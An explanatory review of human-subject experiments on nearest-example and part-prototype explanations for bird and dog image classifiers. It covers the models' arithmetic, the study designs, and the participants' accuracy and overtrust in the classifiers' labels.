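# Human-subject studies of nearest-example and part-prototype explanations for image classifiers

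## Nearest examples and part-prototypes as explanations

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and people cannot tell from the millions of numbers inside such a network why a photograph received its label. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain these decisions. One approach is to compare the new photograph with the training set, the labeled photographs from which the classifier learned. A nearest-example explanation shows the whole training images that are closest to the new photograph in the network's internal representation. A part-prototype explanation matches individual parts of the new photograph, such as the bird's head, to parts of training photographs. Both rest on the assumption that people can judge a label better when they see the comparison. Since about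 2021, researchers have tested that assumption in experiments with paid participants.

People compare whole images when they use a nearest-example explanation, and parts of images when they use a part-prototype explanation. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) describe a photograph of a Sayornis, one of the phoebes, from CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. Their classifier labeled it as an Olive-sided Flycatcher. The nearest-example explanation showed training photographs of Olive-sided Flycatchers that resembled the input as a whole, and all four participants who saw it accepted the wrong label. The experiment included no part-prototype model, but such a model would put a box around the phoebe's head and show a crop of a flycatcher's head beside it, then do the same for the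 breast, the wing and other parts, with a similarity score for each pair.

### Feature vectors and the nearest-neighbor vote

Both displays start with a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through layers of small filters and produces a coarse grid. Each cell of the grid holds a list of numbers that summarizes a region of the image. In ResNet-50, the network that Nguyen and colleagues used, the grid has 7 × 7 cells with 2,048 numbers in each. Averaging over the 49 cells gives the image's feature vector, a single list of 2,048 numbers. Training tends to bring the vectors of images in the same class close together, so the distance between two vectors can measure how similar the images are, though not always as a person would judge it.

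A k-nearest-neighbor classifier, or kNN, needs little more than these vectors. For two images with feature vectors *u* and *v*, it computes the cosine distance

$$D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which depends on the direction of the vectors and not on their length. With vectors of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (6, 8) are at distance 0, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) are at distance 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The classifier sorts all training images by their distance to the input, keeps the *k* closest, and outputs the most common class among them. Nguyen and colleagues tried values of 10, 20, 50 and 100 for *k*, and 20 worked best.

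Suppose the 20 training images closest to the phoebe are nine Olive-sided Flycatchers, seven Sayornis and four Western Wood Pewees. The classifier then outputs Olive-sided Flycatcher with a confidence of 9/20, or 45%, and the participant sees the five closest of the nine Olive-sided Flycatcher images. If the winning class had received only two votes, the display would show a confidence of 10% and two images. The participant sees none of the seven Sayornis images, even if one of them is the closest of all, and the only sign of them is the 45% confidence.

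This form of explanation reduces accuracy only slightly. On CUB, the ordinary output layer of ResNet-50 labeled 85.83% of the test images correctly, while a vote of 20 neighbors using the same features got 85.46% right. Accuracy depends far more on the features, which in this case came from a network first trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs. The kNN's accuracy fell to 54.72% with features learned on ImageNet, which holds about 1.3 million images in 1,000 varied categories, many of them everyday objects. A drawback of averaging over the grid is that the vector includes the background as well as the animal. In one of the paper's examples, the kNN labeled an ibex as a parachute because clouds in a blue sky made the picture resemble parachute scenes.

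### Neighbors as votes and neighbors as illustrations

In a kNN classifier, the displayed images are part of the decision, and removing enough of them from the training set would change the label. Other displays look the same on screen, but their images are not part of the decision. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, let the network ResNet-34 choose a label through its own output layer. They then searched the training images of the chosen class for the three closest to the input and showed those as the explanation. This search returns three images for any label, even an absurd one, however far those images are from the input.

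The 2022 paper draws this contrast and warns that after-the-fact examples may misrepresent how the classifier reached its decision. Participants cannot tell when this happens. The contrast concerns whether the explanation is true of the classifier, which an experiment on human accuracy does not measure directly. However, after-the-fact neighbors let the experimenter keep a single classifier and vary only the explanation. When explanations are part of the decision, each type comes with its own classifier, which makes its own mistakes.

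*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys prototype methods in medical imaging in which comparison with reference images helps shape the network's features. It leaves out ordinary kNN retrieval because the reference images there play no part in training the network. Of the 101 papers it analyzes in detail, 26 offer explanations through image parts or whole cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

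### ProtoPNet

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known part-prototype model, ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"). It too begins with a convolutional network that turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, but it skips the averaging, so each of the 49 cells keeps its own vector, a patch embedding of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a vector of the same length that the model learns during training. Each species has 10 prototypes, so the CUB model has 2,000.

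To classify a photograph, the model computes the squared distance from every prototype to each of the 49 patch embeddings. It converts the distances to similarities and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype:

$$s_j = \max_{z} \; \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the prototype, *z* runs over the patch embeddings, and ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. The score falls steeply as the distance grows. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and very distant patches score close to 0. In an example from the paper, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype head of that species, and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototype wing. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) lists TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet among the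 later models that use cosine similarity instead of this formula.

In the last step, the model calculates a total for each class by weighting and adding up the 2,000 similarity scores. The softmax function then turns these totals into probabilities. At the start of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. A later stage pushes the negative weights toward 0, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it is not that one".

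A toy case with two classes and two prototypes for each makes the arithmetic visible. The distances are invented, and ε is again 0.0001.

| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olive-sided Flycatcher, head | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Olive-sided Flycatcher, breast | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Sayornis, head | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| Sayornis, breast | 0.04 | 3.26 |

With weights of 1 for a class's own prototypes and 0 for the rest, Olive-sided Flycatcher scores 3.04 + 2.40 = 5.44 and Sayornis scores 1.79 + 3.26 = 5.05, so the model predicts Olive-sided Flycatcher with a probability of about 60%. The starting weight of −0.5 for the other class's prototypes would change the totals to 2.92 and 2.33 but not their order. An explanation of the predicted class shows only the two Olive-sided Flycatcher pairs. It leaves out the best single match in the table, which belongs to Sayornis,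 much as the explanation in the kNN example left out the seven Sayornis votes.

ProtoPNet is trained in three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and its patches stay away from the prototypes of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training image of the same class, which allows ProtoPNet to show the prototype as a picture of that patch. The third tunes the weights used to sum the prototype similarity scores into class scores.

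*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third does not, and there is evidence against it. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, show prototypes that point at irrelevant background. They also object to how ProtoPNet displays a match, which is by drawing a rectangle around the most strongly activated 5% of pixels. When those pixels are scattered over the background, the rectangle can include part of the bird, making the match look more sensible than it was.

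Many newer versions replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, whose attention layers mix information among all patches, so the embedding of a head patch also carries information from the rest of the picture. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured the effect by encoding each explained region with every other patch removed. The accuracy of a transformer-based ProtoPNet on CUB fell from 82.9% to 42.6%, and retraining under the same restriction raised it only to 54.3%. In such a model, the crop shows where the match occurred, but much of the evidence comes from elsewhere in the picture.

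### ProtoTree

Two thousand comparisons are too many for anyone to follow, and even the 10 pairs for the winning class make a crowded display. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, a model that instead arranges the prototypes in a binary tree, with one at each node. The prototypes do not belong to particular species. At each node it reaches, the model finds the patch embedding closest to the prototype and computes a similarity of exp(−distance), which lies between 0 and 1. If the similarity is above 0.5, the model treats the prototype as present and sends the image right; otherwise it sends the image left. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the class probabilities. The paper compares the procedure to the game *Guess Who?*, in which players narrow down a set of faces with yes-or-no questions.

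During training, the routing is soft. If the distance at the first node is 0.3, the similarity is 0.74, and 74% of the image's weight goes right. If the distance at the next node is 1.2, the similarity is 0.30, and 70% of the weight reaching that node goes left. The path "present, then absent" carries 0.74 × 0.70, or about 52% of the image's weight. The prediction is a weighted average over all the leaves. For the explanation, Nauta and colleagues switch to hard yes-or-no routing, which gave the same answer as soft routing on 98.7% of the CUB test images.

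A ProtoTree for CUB starts with 511 prototypes, and pruning leaves about 200. Each prediction passes through about eight of them, and never more than nine. Accuracy was 82.2%, against 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but ProtoTree used a larger network that had already been trained on nature photographs. Unlike ProtoPNet's display, the explanation can also use the absence of a part as evidence. In one example, the model predicts Scarlet Tanager because a red chest and a black wing are present and a black stripe near the eye is absent. For the stripe, the reader has to agree that two image parts do *not* match. Some prototypes show background. One path to White-breasted Nuthatch includes a patch of sky, and a green leaf separates Gray Catbird from Black Tern. The authors count this as a merit because the tree exposes a learned bias, but it is a merit only if readers notice the bias.

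### What participants do and how researchers score it

Experimenters ask participants to verify a label, predict the classifier's output, or correct it. Most of the experiments use CUB because lay people cannot name its bird species unaided and so have a reason to use the explanation. They can recognize many ImageNet objects without help.

Verification is usually an accept-or-reject task, in which the participant sees one predicted label or one explanation and judges whether the classifier is right. In the 2022 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, participants saw the photograph, the label, the confidence and the explanation, and answered yes or no to a question such as "Is this junco?". *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a Princeton framework for comparing different kinds of visual explanation, calls this the agreement task and hides the species name so that participants cannot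 use prior knowledge.

Nguyen and colleagues drew 300 correct and 300 wrong predictions from each classifier, which puts chance at 50%. Without this balance, a participant who accepted every prediction from a classifier that is right on 85 photographs out of 100 would score 85%, so plain accuracy would be a poor measure of how well participants tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The hit rate is the share of correct predictions that participants accept. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the hit rate and the share of wrong predictions that participants reject. Overtrust is the share of wrong predictions that they accept.

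A small pilot study by Tomczyk and colleagues shows why one rate alone can be misleading. Its 33 participants saw, among other things, part outlines and heatmaps from a classifier called PDiscoFormer. They accepted 77.6% of its correct predictions, but also 76.0% of its wrong ones (the overtrust rate). Their balanced accuracy was therefore only 50.8%.

Kim and colleagues designed a second verification task, the four-way choice task, to counter this readiness to agree. Participants see explanations for four candidate classes side by side and must pick the correct class. Chance accuracy is 25%. HIVE calls this task "distinction", but some other papers use that word for the accept-or-reject task.

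In a model-prediction task, the participant guesses which class the classifier chose, whether or not it is correct. Tomczyk and colleagues score each answer against both the true species and the classifier's output. If the classifier mistakes a phoebe for a flycatcher, a participant who answers "phoebe" is right about the species but wrong about the classifier's output. With four options, chance accuracy is again 25%.

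In correction tasks, people take part in the final decision. In the setup Nguyen and colleagues tested, the classifier decides the images on which it has high confidence, and people only accept or reject its label on the rest. Rejecting a wrong label counts as correct, even though nobody has identified the bird. Team accuracy is the accuracy over all images. If the classifier decides 80% of the images and is right on 95% of those, and people are right on 60% of the remainder, team accuracy is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%. Complementary performance means that the team is more accurate than either the classifier or people alone.

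## Accept-or-reject experiments with nearest training examples

Anh Nguyen's group at Auburn University ran most of the accept-or-reject experiments with nearest examples, starting in 2021. In nearly all of them, the examples made people more likely to accept a label. As a result, people accepted more correct labels but also more wrong ones, especially for dog breeds and bird species that lay people can hardly tell apart.

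### Nearest examples against heatmaps

Heatmaps, a common way to explain an image classifier, color the pixels that mattered most for the label. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues compared two heatmap methods, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, with the three nearest training images from the predicted class, showing each to a separate group of participants. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a program that marks the most prominent object in any picture without reference to the classifier, and a fifth saw no explanation. All five groups saw the photograph and ResNet-34's label and confidence, so only the explanation differed.

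The experiment had two versions, one with ImageNet and one with Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet covering 120 dog breeds. Each version used 450 images. The network had labeled 150 ordinary photographs correctly and 150 incorrectly. The other 150 were adversarial images, which are photographs with pixel changes too small to mislead a person but designed to make the network err. Two-thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

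The 320 lay participants came from Prolific, an online recruiting platform. Each worked with one kind of display, practiced on five images with feedback, and then judged 30 images that counted toward the results. Ten more images with obvious answers were used to screen out inattentive participants. Before each judgment, all participants read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random training images from it. Even the group without an explanation therefore saw training examples, but these were not the closest ones and did not appear next to the photograph. The experiment measures what the closest examples add to this information.

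| Display | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Object heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, participants who saw the nearest examples did best. Their lead over those who saw GradCAM or the object heatmap was statistically significant, but the paper reports no significant lead over those who saw no explanation. On dogs, they did significantly worse than participants who saw no explanation, and every group scored below the 67% they would have scored by rejecting every prediction.

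The appendix of the paper by Nguyen and colleagues separates the results for ordinary photographs by whether the network was right. With ImageNet, the nearest examples raised participants' acceptance of correct labels from 85.62% without an explanation to 89.28%, and their rejection of wrong ones from 60.80% to 63.33%. With dogs, acceptance of correct labels rose from 75.14% to 79.56%, but rejection of wrong ones fell from 41.71% to 33.01%, so overtrust increased.

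Nearest examples can make a wrong label easy to spot. When the network labeled a bird called a bee eater as a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets all had a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked. With dogs, the nearest examples often come from a breed that looks almost the same as the right one. The authors give the Bernese mountain dog and the Gordon setter as a pair that lay people confuse.

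The ImageNet and dog results differ most where the network was wrong and participants could see a warning on the screen, a confidence score below 30%. Nearest examples raised the rejection rate for these wrong labels from 78.64% to 88.60% on ImageNet but lowered it from 66.96% to 56.00% on dogs. The drop on dogs suggests that a few look-alike dogs influenced participants more than the low confidence score did.

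Results on adversarial images were similar. On ImageNet, participants shown nearest examples rejected 75.07% of the wrong labels, about four percentage points more than participants who saw only the classifier's confidence. On dogs, the published averages imply that participants shown nearest examples rejected about 58%, compared with 68% for those without an explanation.

Whether nearest examples harm accuracy on dogs depends on how many of the test images the network mislabels, because the examples encourage people to accept its labels. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs in their natural proportions, where 71% are dogs that the network labels correctly and with high confidence. Participants with nearest examples accepted 97.46% of those, compared with 86.67% for participants without an explanation. The estimated accuracy of participants with nearest examples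 was 82.88%, the highest of any group and slightly above the 81.14% from a fixed rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 50%.

The authors also tested 11 machine learning and computer vision researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw nearest examples averaged 76.67% accuracy, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.00%. The test had no group without an explanation, and with so few participants, the results are only weak evidence that researchers do better with nearest examples than with GradCAM.

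### How EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr match patches

In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that mark which parts of a training image resemble the input, since showing the whole image alone does not identify them. Their explanations consist of patch correspondences, which are pairs of matching regions, one in the input and one in a whole training image.

Both classifiers first use ordinary kNN to find the 50 training images closest to the input. They then compare the input patch by patch with each of these images, re-rank the images by the resulting score, and label the input by a vote among the top 20. The patches are the 49 cells of the network's grid, so two images have 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible patch pairs. Only five of these pairs count toward the score, and the participant sees all five.

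EMD-Corr takes its name from the earth mover's distance. One can picture the patches of the input as piles of earth and the patches of the training image as holes. The size of a pile or hole is the importance of the patch, which EMD-Corr estimates from the similarity between that patch and the other image as a whole. Moving earth from patch *i* to patch *j* costs more when the two patches look less alike to the network. If *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the cosine distance between them and *f<sub>ij</sub>* the share of the earth that goes from one to the other, the algorithm looks for the plan with the lowest total cost:

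$$\min_{f} \; \sum_{i=1}^{49} \sum_{j=1}^{49} d_{ij} f_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} f_{ij} = 1$$

EMD-Corr keeps the five pairs of patches that carry the most earth and sums *d<sub>ij</sub>f<sub>ij</sub>* over only those five. If each pair carries 4% of the earth and its patches are a cosine distance of 0.2 apart, the training image scores 5 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.04. With a distance of 0.3 instead, an image would score 0.06 and rank lower.

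CHM-Corr works in the opposite order. A separate network, convolutional Hough matching (CHM), first matches each of the input's 49 patches to a patch in the training image. CHM-Corr then discards the input patches that are not similar enough to the training image as a whole. From the remaining pairs, it takes the five with the highest cosine similarity and adds up their similarities.

The participant sees up to five training images of the predicted class, each with its five pairs in colored boxes. In preliminary trials, images with nine or more pairs were too crowded to read, and three pairs gave too little information. Unlike ProtoPNet, neither classifier learns a fixed set of prototypes, and each matching region is shown within its full training image rather than as a crop. The boxes are not restricted to the bird, and some fall on the background.

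The extra step slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary test images. EMD-Corr labeled 84.98% of the CUB test images correctly and CHM-Corr 83.27%, compared with 85.46% for the plain kNN.

### What the boxes add

The authors recruited 354 people for ImageNet and 355 for CUB, all of whom had passed a short screening test without a mistake. About 60 people worked with each display, and each judged 30 predictions, about half of them wrong. As in 2021, everyone saw sample images of the predicted class before each trial, six for CUB. Because many ImageNet labels had turned out to be disputable in the 2021 study, the authors scored the answers against ImageNet-ReaL, a revised set of labels.

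The experiment compared six displays: an ordinary ResNet-50's labels with no explanation, kNN, EMD-Corr, CHM-Corr, and versions of the last two with the boxes hidden. Hiding the boxes was the only change in those versions, which kept the same classifier and training images.

| Display | ImageNet accuracy | CUB accuracy | CUB: correct predictions accepted | CUB: wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
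| No explanation | 81.56% | 65.50% | 89.87% | 41.22% |
| kNN | 75.76% | 64.75% | 96.28% | 33.22% |
| EMD-Corr | 78.87% | 67.64% | 84.94% | 50.34% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.72% | 64.12% | 92.88% | 35.36% |
| CHM-Corr | 77.23% | 69.72% | 85.99% | 53.45% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.56% | 65.72% | 92.66% | 38.78% |

The paper states some of the rates in the last two columns, and the others are calculated from its overall figures. Half the predictions were wrong, so if *A* is the accuracy and *Y* is the percentage of all predictions that participants accepted, they accepted *Y* + *A* − 50 percent of the correct predictions and *Y* − *A* + 50 percent of the wrong ones. For kNN on CUB, *Y* was 81.53 and *A* was 64.75, so participants accepted 96.28% of the correct predictions and 66.78% of the wrong ones.

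On CUB, participants were significantly more accurate with EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr than with any of the displays without boxes. Participants who saw kNN examples were no more accurate than those who saw no explanation, and they accepted two-thirds of the wrong predictions. The differences are smaller in practice than they appear in the table, because team accuracy on CUB varied by only about one point between methods when the classifiers decided the cases they were confident about and people decided the rest.

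Comparisons between the four classifiers need caution because each group judged different photographs with different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others. The confidence shown on screen also differed in meaning, since it was a probability from the output layer for ResNet-50 and a share of 20 votes for the others. The eight-point gap in rejected errors between kNN and no explanation could come from the examples, from mistakes that were harder to spot, or from both.

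A kNN's mistakes are probably harder for people to catch. It errs only when a wrong class wins the vote among the 20 nearest images, so nearly every error comes with several images of that class that the network rates as similar to the input. In the 2021 study, ResNet-34 chose the label before the neighbors were retrieved, so the nearest lorikeets could look nothing like a bee eater mislabeled as a lorikeet. This difference may explain why nearest examples came first on ImageNet in 2021 but scored almost six points below no explanation in 2022. Nguyen and colleagues cite the different images and decisions as a possible influence.

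They also describe one ImageNet photograph in which both ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr mislabeled a tow truck as a cab. All the participants who saw no explanation rejected the label, while three of the six who saw EMD-Corr's training images, with or without boxes, accepted it. A single picture is weak evidence, but all the participants were judging the same wrong label.

The hidden-box versions allow a cleaner comparison because the classifier stays the same. On CUB, the boxes added 3.5 points of accuracy for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr. On ImageNet, they added 1.2 points for EMD-Corr and subtracted 0.3 for CHM-Corr, but neither difference was significant. The boxes may help less on ImageNet because people already know what objects such as teapots look like.

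On CUB, people shown the re-ranked images without the boxes did no better than people shown the kNN's images, give or take a point. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr help people reject errors because their training images are more varied than the kNN's and so offer more evidence against a wrong label. But the groups who saw these varied images without boxes still accepted more than 60% of the wrong predictions. Their other suggestion, that people begin to doubt a prediction when a box falls on a branch or a patch of sky, fits the figures better.

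Such doubt is not the same as better judgment. A person can catch more wrong labels simply by rejecting more labels, and the boxes did lower the acceptance of correct predictions by seven or eight points. Signal detection theory separates the two effects with an index called d′:

$$d' = z(\text{share of correct predictions accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong predictions accepted})$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A person who cannot tell right labels from wrong ones has a d′ of 0, however often that person answers yes. The paper does not use d′, but it can be computed from the rates in the table. For CHM-Corr, d′ is 1.17 both with and without the boxes. For EMD-Corr, it is 1.04 with them and 1.09 without. By this measure, the boxes did not make people any better at telling right labels from wrong ones. They made people accept fewer predictions,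 and that alone was enough to raise accuracy because participants had been accepting three in four predictions when only half were right.

The calculation is rough because it pools all participants and assumes bell-shaped distributions. Still, it raises the possibility that telling participants to be more skeptical would have had as much effect as the boxes. None of these experiments included such an instruction.

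People with expertise in machine learning also accept many wrong predictions. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always*, showed CHM-Corr's explanations of CUB images to 18 people, most of them graduate students in the field. With the ordinary display, participants accepted 85.21% of the correct predictions and rejected 60.13% of the wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 72.68%.

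In another version of the display, participants could choose which patches of the input CHM-Corr should use and then see what it predicted. They did so about twice per image, but their accuracy of 73.57% was not significantly higher. The breakdown suggests that they treated an unchanged label as a sign that it was correct. They rejected a wrong label 65.43% of the time when changing the patches led CHM-Corr to the right one, but 52.55% of the time when CHM-Corr repeated the wrong label. The authors offer two reasons why accuracy did not improve significantly. The birds in CUB are mostly large and centered, so the automatic choice of patches is already adequate, and in many cases no choice of patches leads CHM-Corr to the right species.

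### Why examples from a single class mislead

When a display shows neighbors from the predicted class only, the search picks the members of that class that look most like the input. If the class is wrong, these are the most misleading images in it. For example, a gull species may include young and old birds, in flight and on the water, but the participant sees only the five that best match the photograph in pose and plumage. Their similarity to the input is weak evidence that the label is right, because the search returns the closest matches in the predicted class even when the label is wrong.

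The participant also sees no examples from a competing class. To reject "Western Gull", a person has to decide that the bird in the photograph differs from the Western Gulls on the screen by more than Western Gulls differ from one another, and a lay person doesn't know how much they vary. In the 2022 study, the error that kNN participants missed most often was a California Gull labeled "Western Gull", which they wrongly accepted 21 times. If the screen had also shown a California Gull, participants could have judged which of the two birds matched the photograph better, which takes no knowledge of gulls.

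In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested probable-class nearest neighbors. They showed participants five images, one from each of the classifier's five most probable classes, instead of the usual five from the top class. Participants still judged whether the classifier's first choice was correct.

The label came from a combined system. A ResNet-50 proposed the ten most probable species, a second network compared the input with the nearest training image of each, and the product of the two networks' scores decided the final order. This system labeled 88.59% of the CUB test images correctly. For the human study, the authors drew 300 correct and 300 wrong predictions from it. Sixty volunteers from their own institution judged 30 images each, 33 of them with five examples from the top class and 27 with one from each of five classes. (An appendix gives 35 and 25, but the number of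 recorded answers fits 33 and 27.)

| Display | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Accuracy over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples from the top class | 90.99% | 22.28% | 54.55% |
| One example from each of five classes | 79.78% | 49.31% | 64.58% |

Participants who saw only the top class did barely better than chance and accepted more than three in four wrong predictions. When shown five classes, participants caught more than twice as many errors but also rejected one in five correct predictions.

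The ten-point gap in overall accuracy slightly overstates the new display's benefit. By chance, the group shown only the top class judged more wrong predictions (525) than correct ones (465), and it was less accurate on the wrong ones. Balanced accuracy rises by about eight points, from 56.6% to 64.5%. Greater caution accounts for part of this gain, but d′ also rises, from 0.58 to 0.82, as one would expect if seeing the rival species helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones and did not just make them more doubtful. With 60 participants and no screening for attention, the difference in d′ could still be due to chance.

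Rival images can help only if the correct species is among them, and it usually is. The underlying ResNet-50 ranked the correct species first for 85.86% of the CUB test images and in the top five for 97.48%. So when its first choice was wrong, the correct species was among the next four about 82% of the time. The human study used the combined system, which ranks species somewhat differently, but the share is probably similar.

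To show how serious overtrust is, the PCNN paper cites the 2022 study as finding that people accepted 81.5% of wrong predictions on CUB. This appears to be a misreading. In the 2022 appendix, 81.53% is the share of all predictions, right and wrong, that kNN participants accepted. Nguyen and colleagues report that the same participants rejected 33.22% of the wrong predictions, so they accepted 66.78%. That is still poor, but it is almost 15 points lower than the PCNN paper's figure.

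The top-class group in the PCNN study did even worse, with an overtrust of 77.72%. One possible cause is that the classifier's second network was there to separate species that look alike, so the remaining mistakes were ones that a close comparison of images had not corrected. The participants also differed, as one study used volunteers without a screening test and the other used paid, screened participants.

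Another remedy still shows people images from the predicted class but selects them differently. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) chose typical members of the class instead of close matches. They used handwritten digits in Kannada, a southern Indian script that native English speakers cannot read. Their method first builds an average picture of each digit by taking the median of every pixel over the training images. It then finds the regions that matter most for the classifier's decision and selects the three training images that differ least from the average picture in those regions. According to the paper's formula, this ranking does not depend on the input, so when the classifier predicts the wrong digit, people see clear examples of that digit whether or not they resemble the input.

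The 98 participants rated how correct the labels of 36 digits seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels received an average rating of 2.83 with the nearest examples and 2.49 with typical examples, a significant difference. Ratings of correct labels were nearly the same (4.35 and 4.33). People also took less time with typical examples, 12.9 seconds per digit compared with 15.7 with the nearest examples.

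Here people became more critical of the wrong labels only, whereas on CUB both the boxes and the rival species lowered acceptance of correct predictions. But the digits are clean, centered and nearly flat, so an average of them still looks like a digit. The pixel median of a few dozen photographs of a gull in different poses and from different sides would be a gray blur, so the method would need another way to define a typical image before anyone could try it on birds.

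## Accept-or-reject and multiple-choice experiments with part-prototypes

Kim and colleagues ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree as part of HIVE. With both models, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. The later accept-or-reject studies reused much of HIVE's design and also found high overtrust on birds.

### The design of HIVE

HIVE comprises 19 studies with 50 participants each. Five tested ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, all on CUB. The other 14 tested heatmaps from GradCAM and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All were in the United States and had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%. Each study used ten sets of images, and five people worked through each set.

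Kim and colleagues hid the class names, so participants without explanations would have had nothing to judge. HIVE therefore has no control group without explanations and compares its results with chance. A score above 50% in the accept-or-reject task means people got some useful information from the explanation, but it does not show that they did better than they would have with a label and a confidence score, which the Auburn group's participants always saw.

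The full explanations were too complicated for lay people. A ProtoPNet explanation, for example, shows up to ten prototypes for the predicted class, each with its source image, a heatmap, a similarity score and a weight. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues showed only the matches between image regions and prototypes, in random order. They explain in *Supplementary material for “HIVE”* that they wanted to learn which matches people themselves find similar, and that scores or a ranking would have influenced the answers. Participants rated the similarity of each pair before they judged the prediction as a whole.

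ProtoTree's path of up to ten decisions also overwhelmed people in the pilots. The researchers removed its similarity scores too, and turned the path from horizontal to vertical so participants could follow it by scrolling down. In the four-way choice task, participants made only the last two decisions on the path.

### Accept-or-reject results

Each participant judged ten predictions, five correct and five wrong, on a four-point scale from "confident prediction is incorrect" to "confident prediction is correct". Either of the two answers on the "correct" side counted as acceptance. In two additional versions of the heatmap studies, participants also saw three training images from the predicted class. The table gives the results for CUB. The last column is the mean of the other two.

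| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 46.4% | 59.8% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 37.2% | 51.6% |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 42.4% | 59.0% |
| BagNet heatmap and three training images | 83.6% | 44.4% | 64.0% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.4% | 32.8% | 52.6% |
| GradCAM heatmap and three training images | 83.2% | 36.8% | 60.0% |

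Overtrust was 53.6% with ProtoPNet and 62.8% with ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's participants could tell correct predictions from wrong ones to some extent, with a d′ of 0.53. For ProtoTree, d′ was 0.09, so participants accepted wrong predictions almost as readily as correct ones. The gap between the two models is uncertain because, with 50 people in each group, chance alone could produce differences of seven points on correct predictions and nine on wrong ones.

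ProtoTree's participants seem to have differed in how readily they accepted predictions, but hardly at all in skill. The share of wrong predictions that each person rejected had a standard deviation of 34.4 points. If everyone had rejected each wrong prediction with the same probability of 37.2%, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 22 points with five answers per person. Some people must therefore have accepted nearly everything, while others rejected most predictions. Their overall accuracy, in contrast, had a standard deviation of 15.2 points, about what would be expected if each person had guessed at random on ten predictions.

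Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates to confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation for a prediction tend to believe it. The results are consistent with this but do not establish it, because people who expect a classifier to be right most of the time would also accept more than half of its predictions. HIVE has no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of that expectation.

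HIVE also tested heatmap explanations with three whole training images added, to give those groups information similar to the prototype source images that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree already show. This allows a rough comparison between whole images and image parts. The added images raised balanced accuracy by 7.4 points for GradCAM and 5.0 for BagNet, mostly because people accepted more correct predictions. GradCAM then did as well as ProtoPNet with its matched parts, and BagNet did slightly better. The classifiers were different and made different mistakes, so this does not show that whole images are as good as parts. But HIVE provides no evidence that matching the parts helps people more than showing them a few pictures of the predicted species.

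### The four-way choice task

Participants who tend to believe explanations will accept most predictions in the accept-or-reject task, so they will score well on the correct ones. The four-way choice task removes this advantage because at most one of the four explanations can be right, and participants have to decide which is best. For example, the explanation for the flycatcher may convincingly match the bird's head to a flycatcher's head, but the explanation for the phoebe may contain an equally convincing match.

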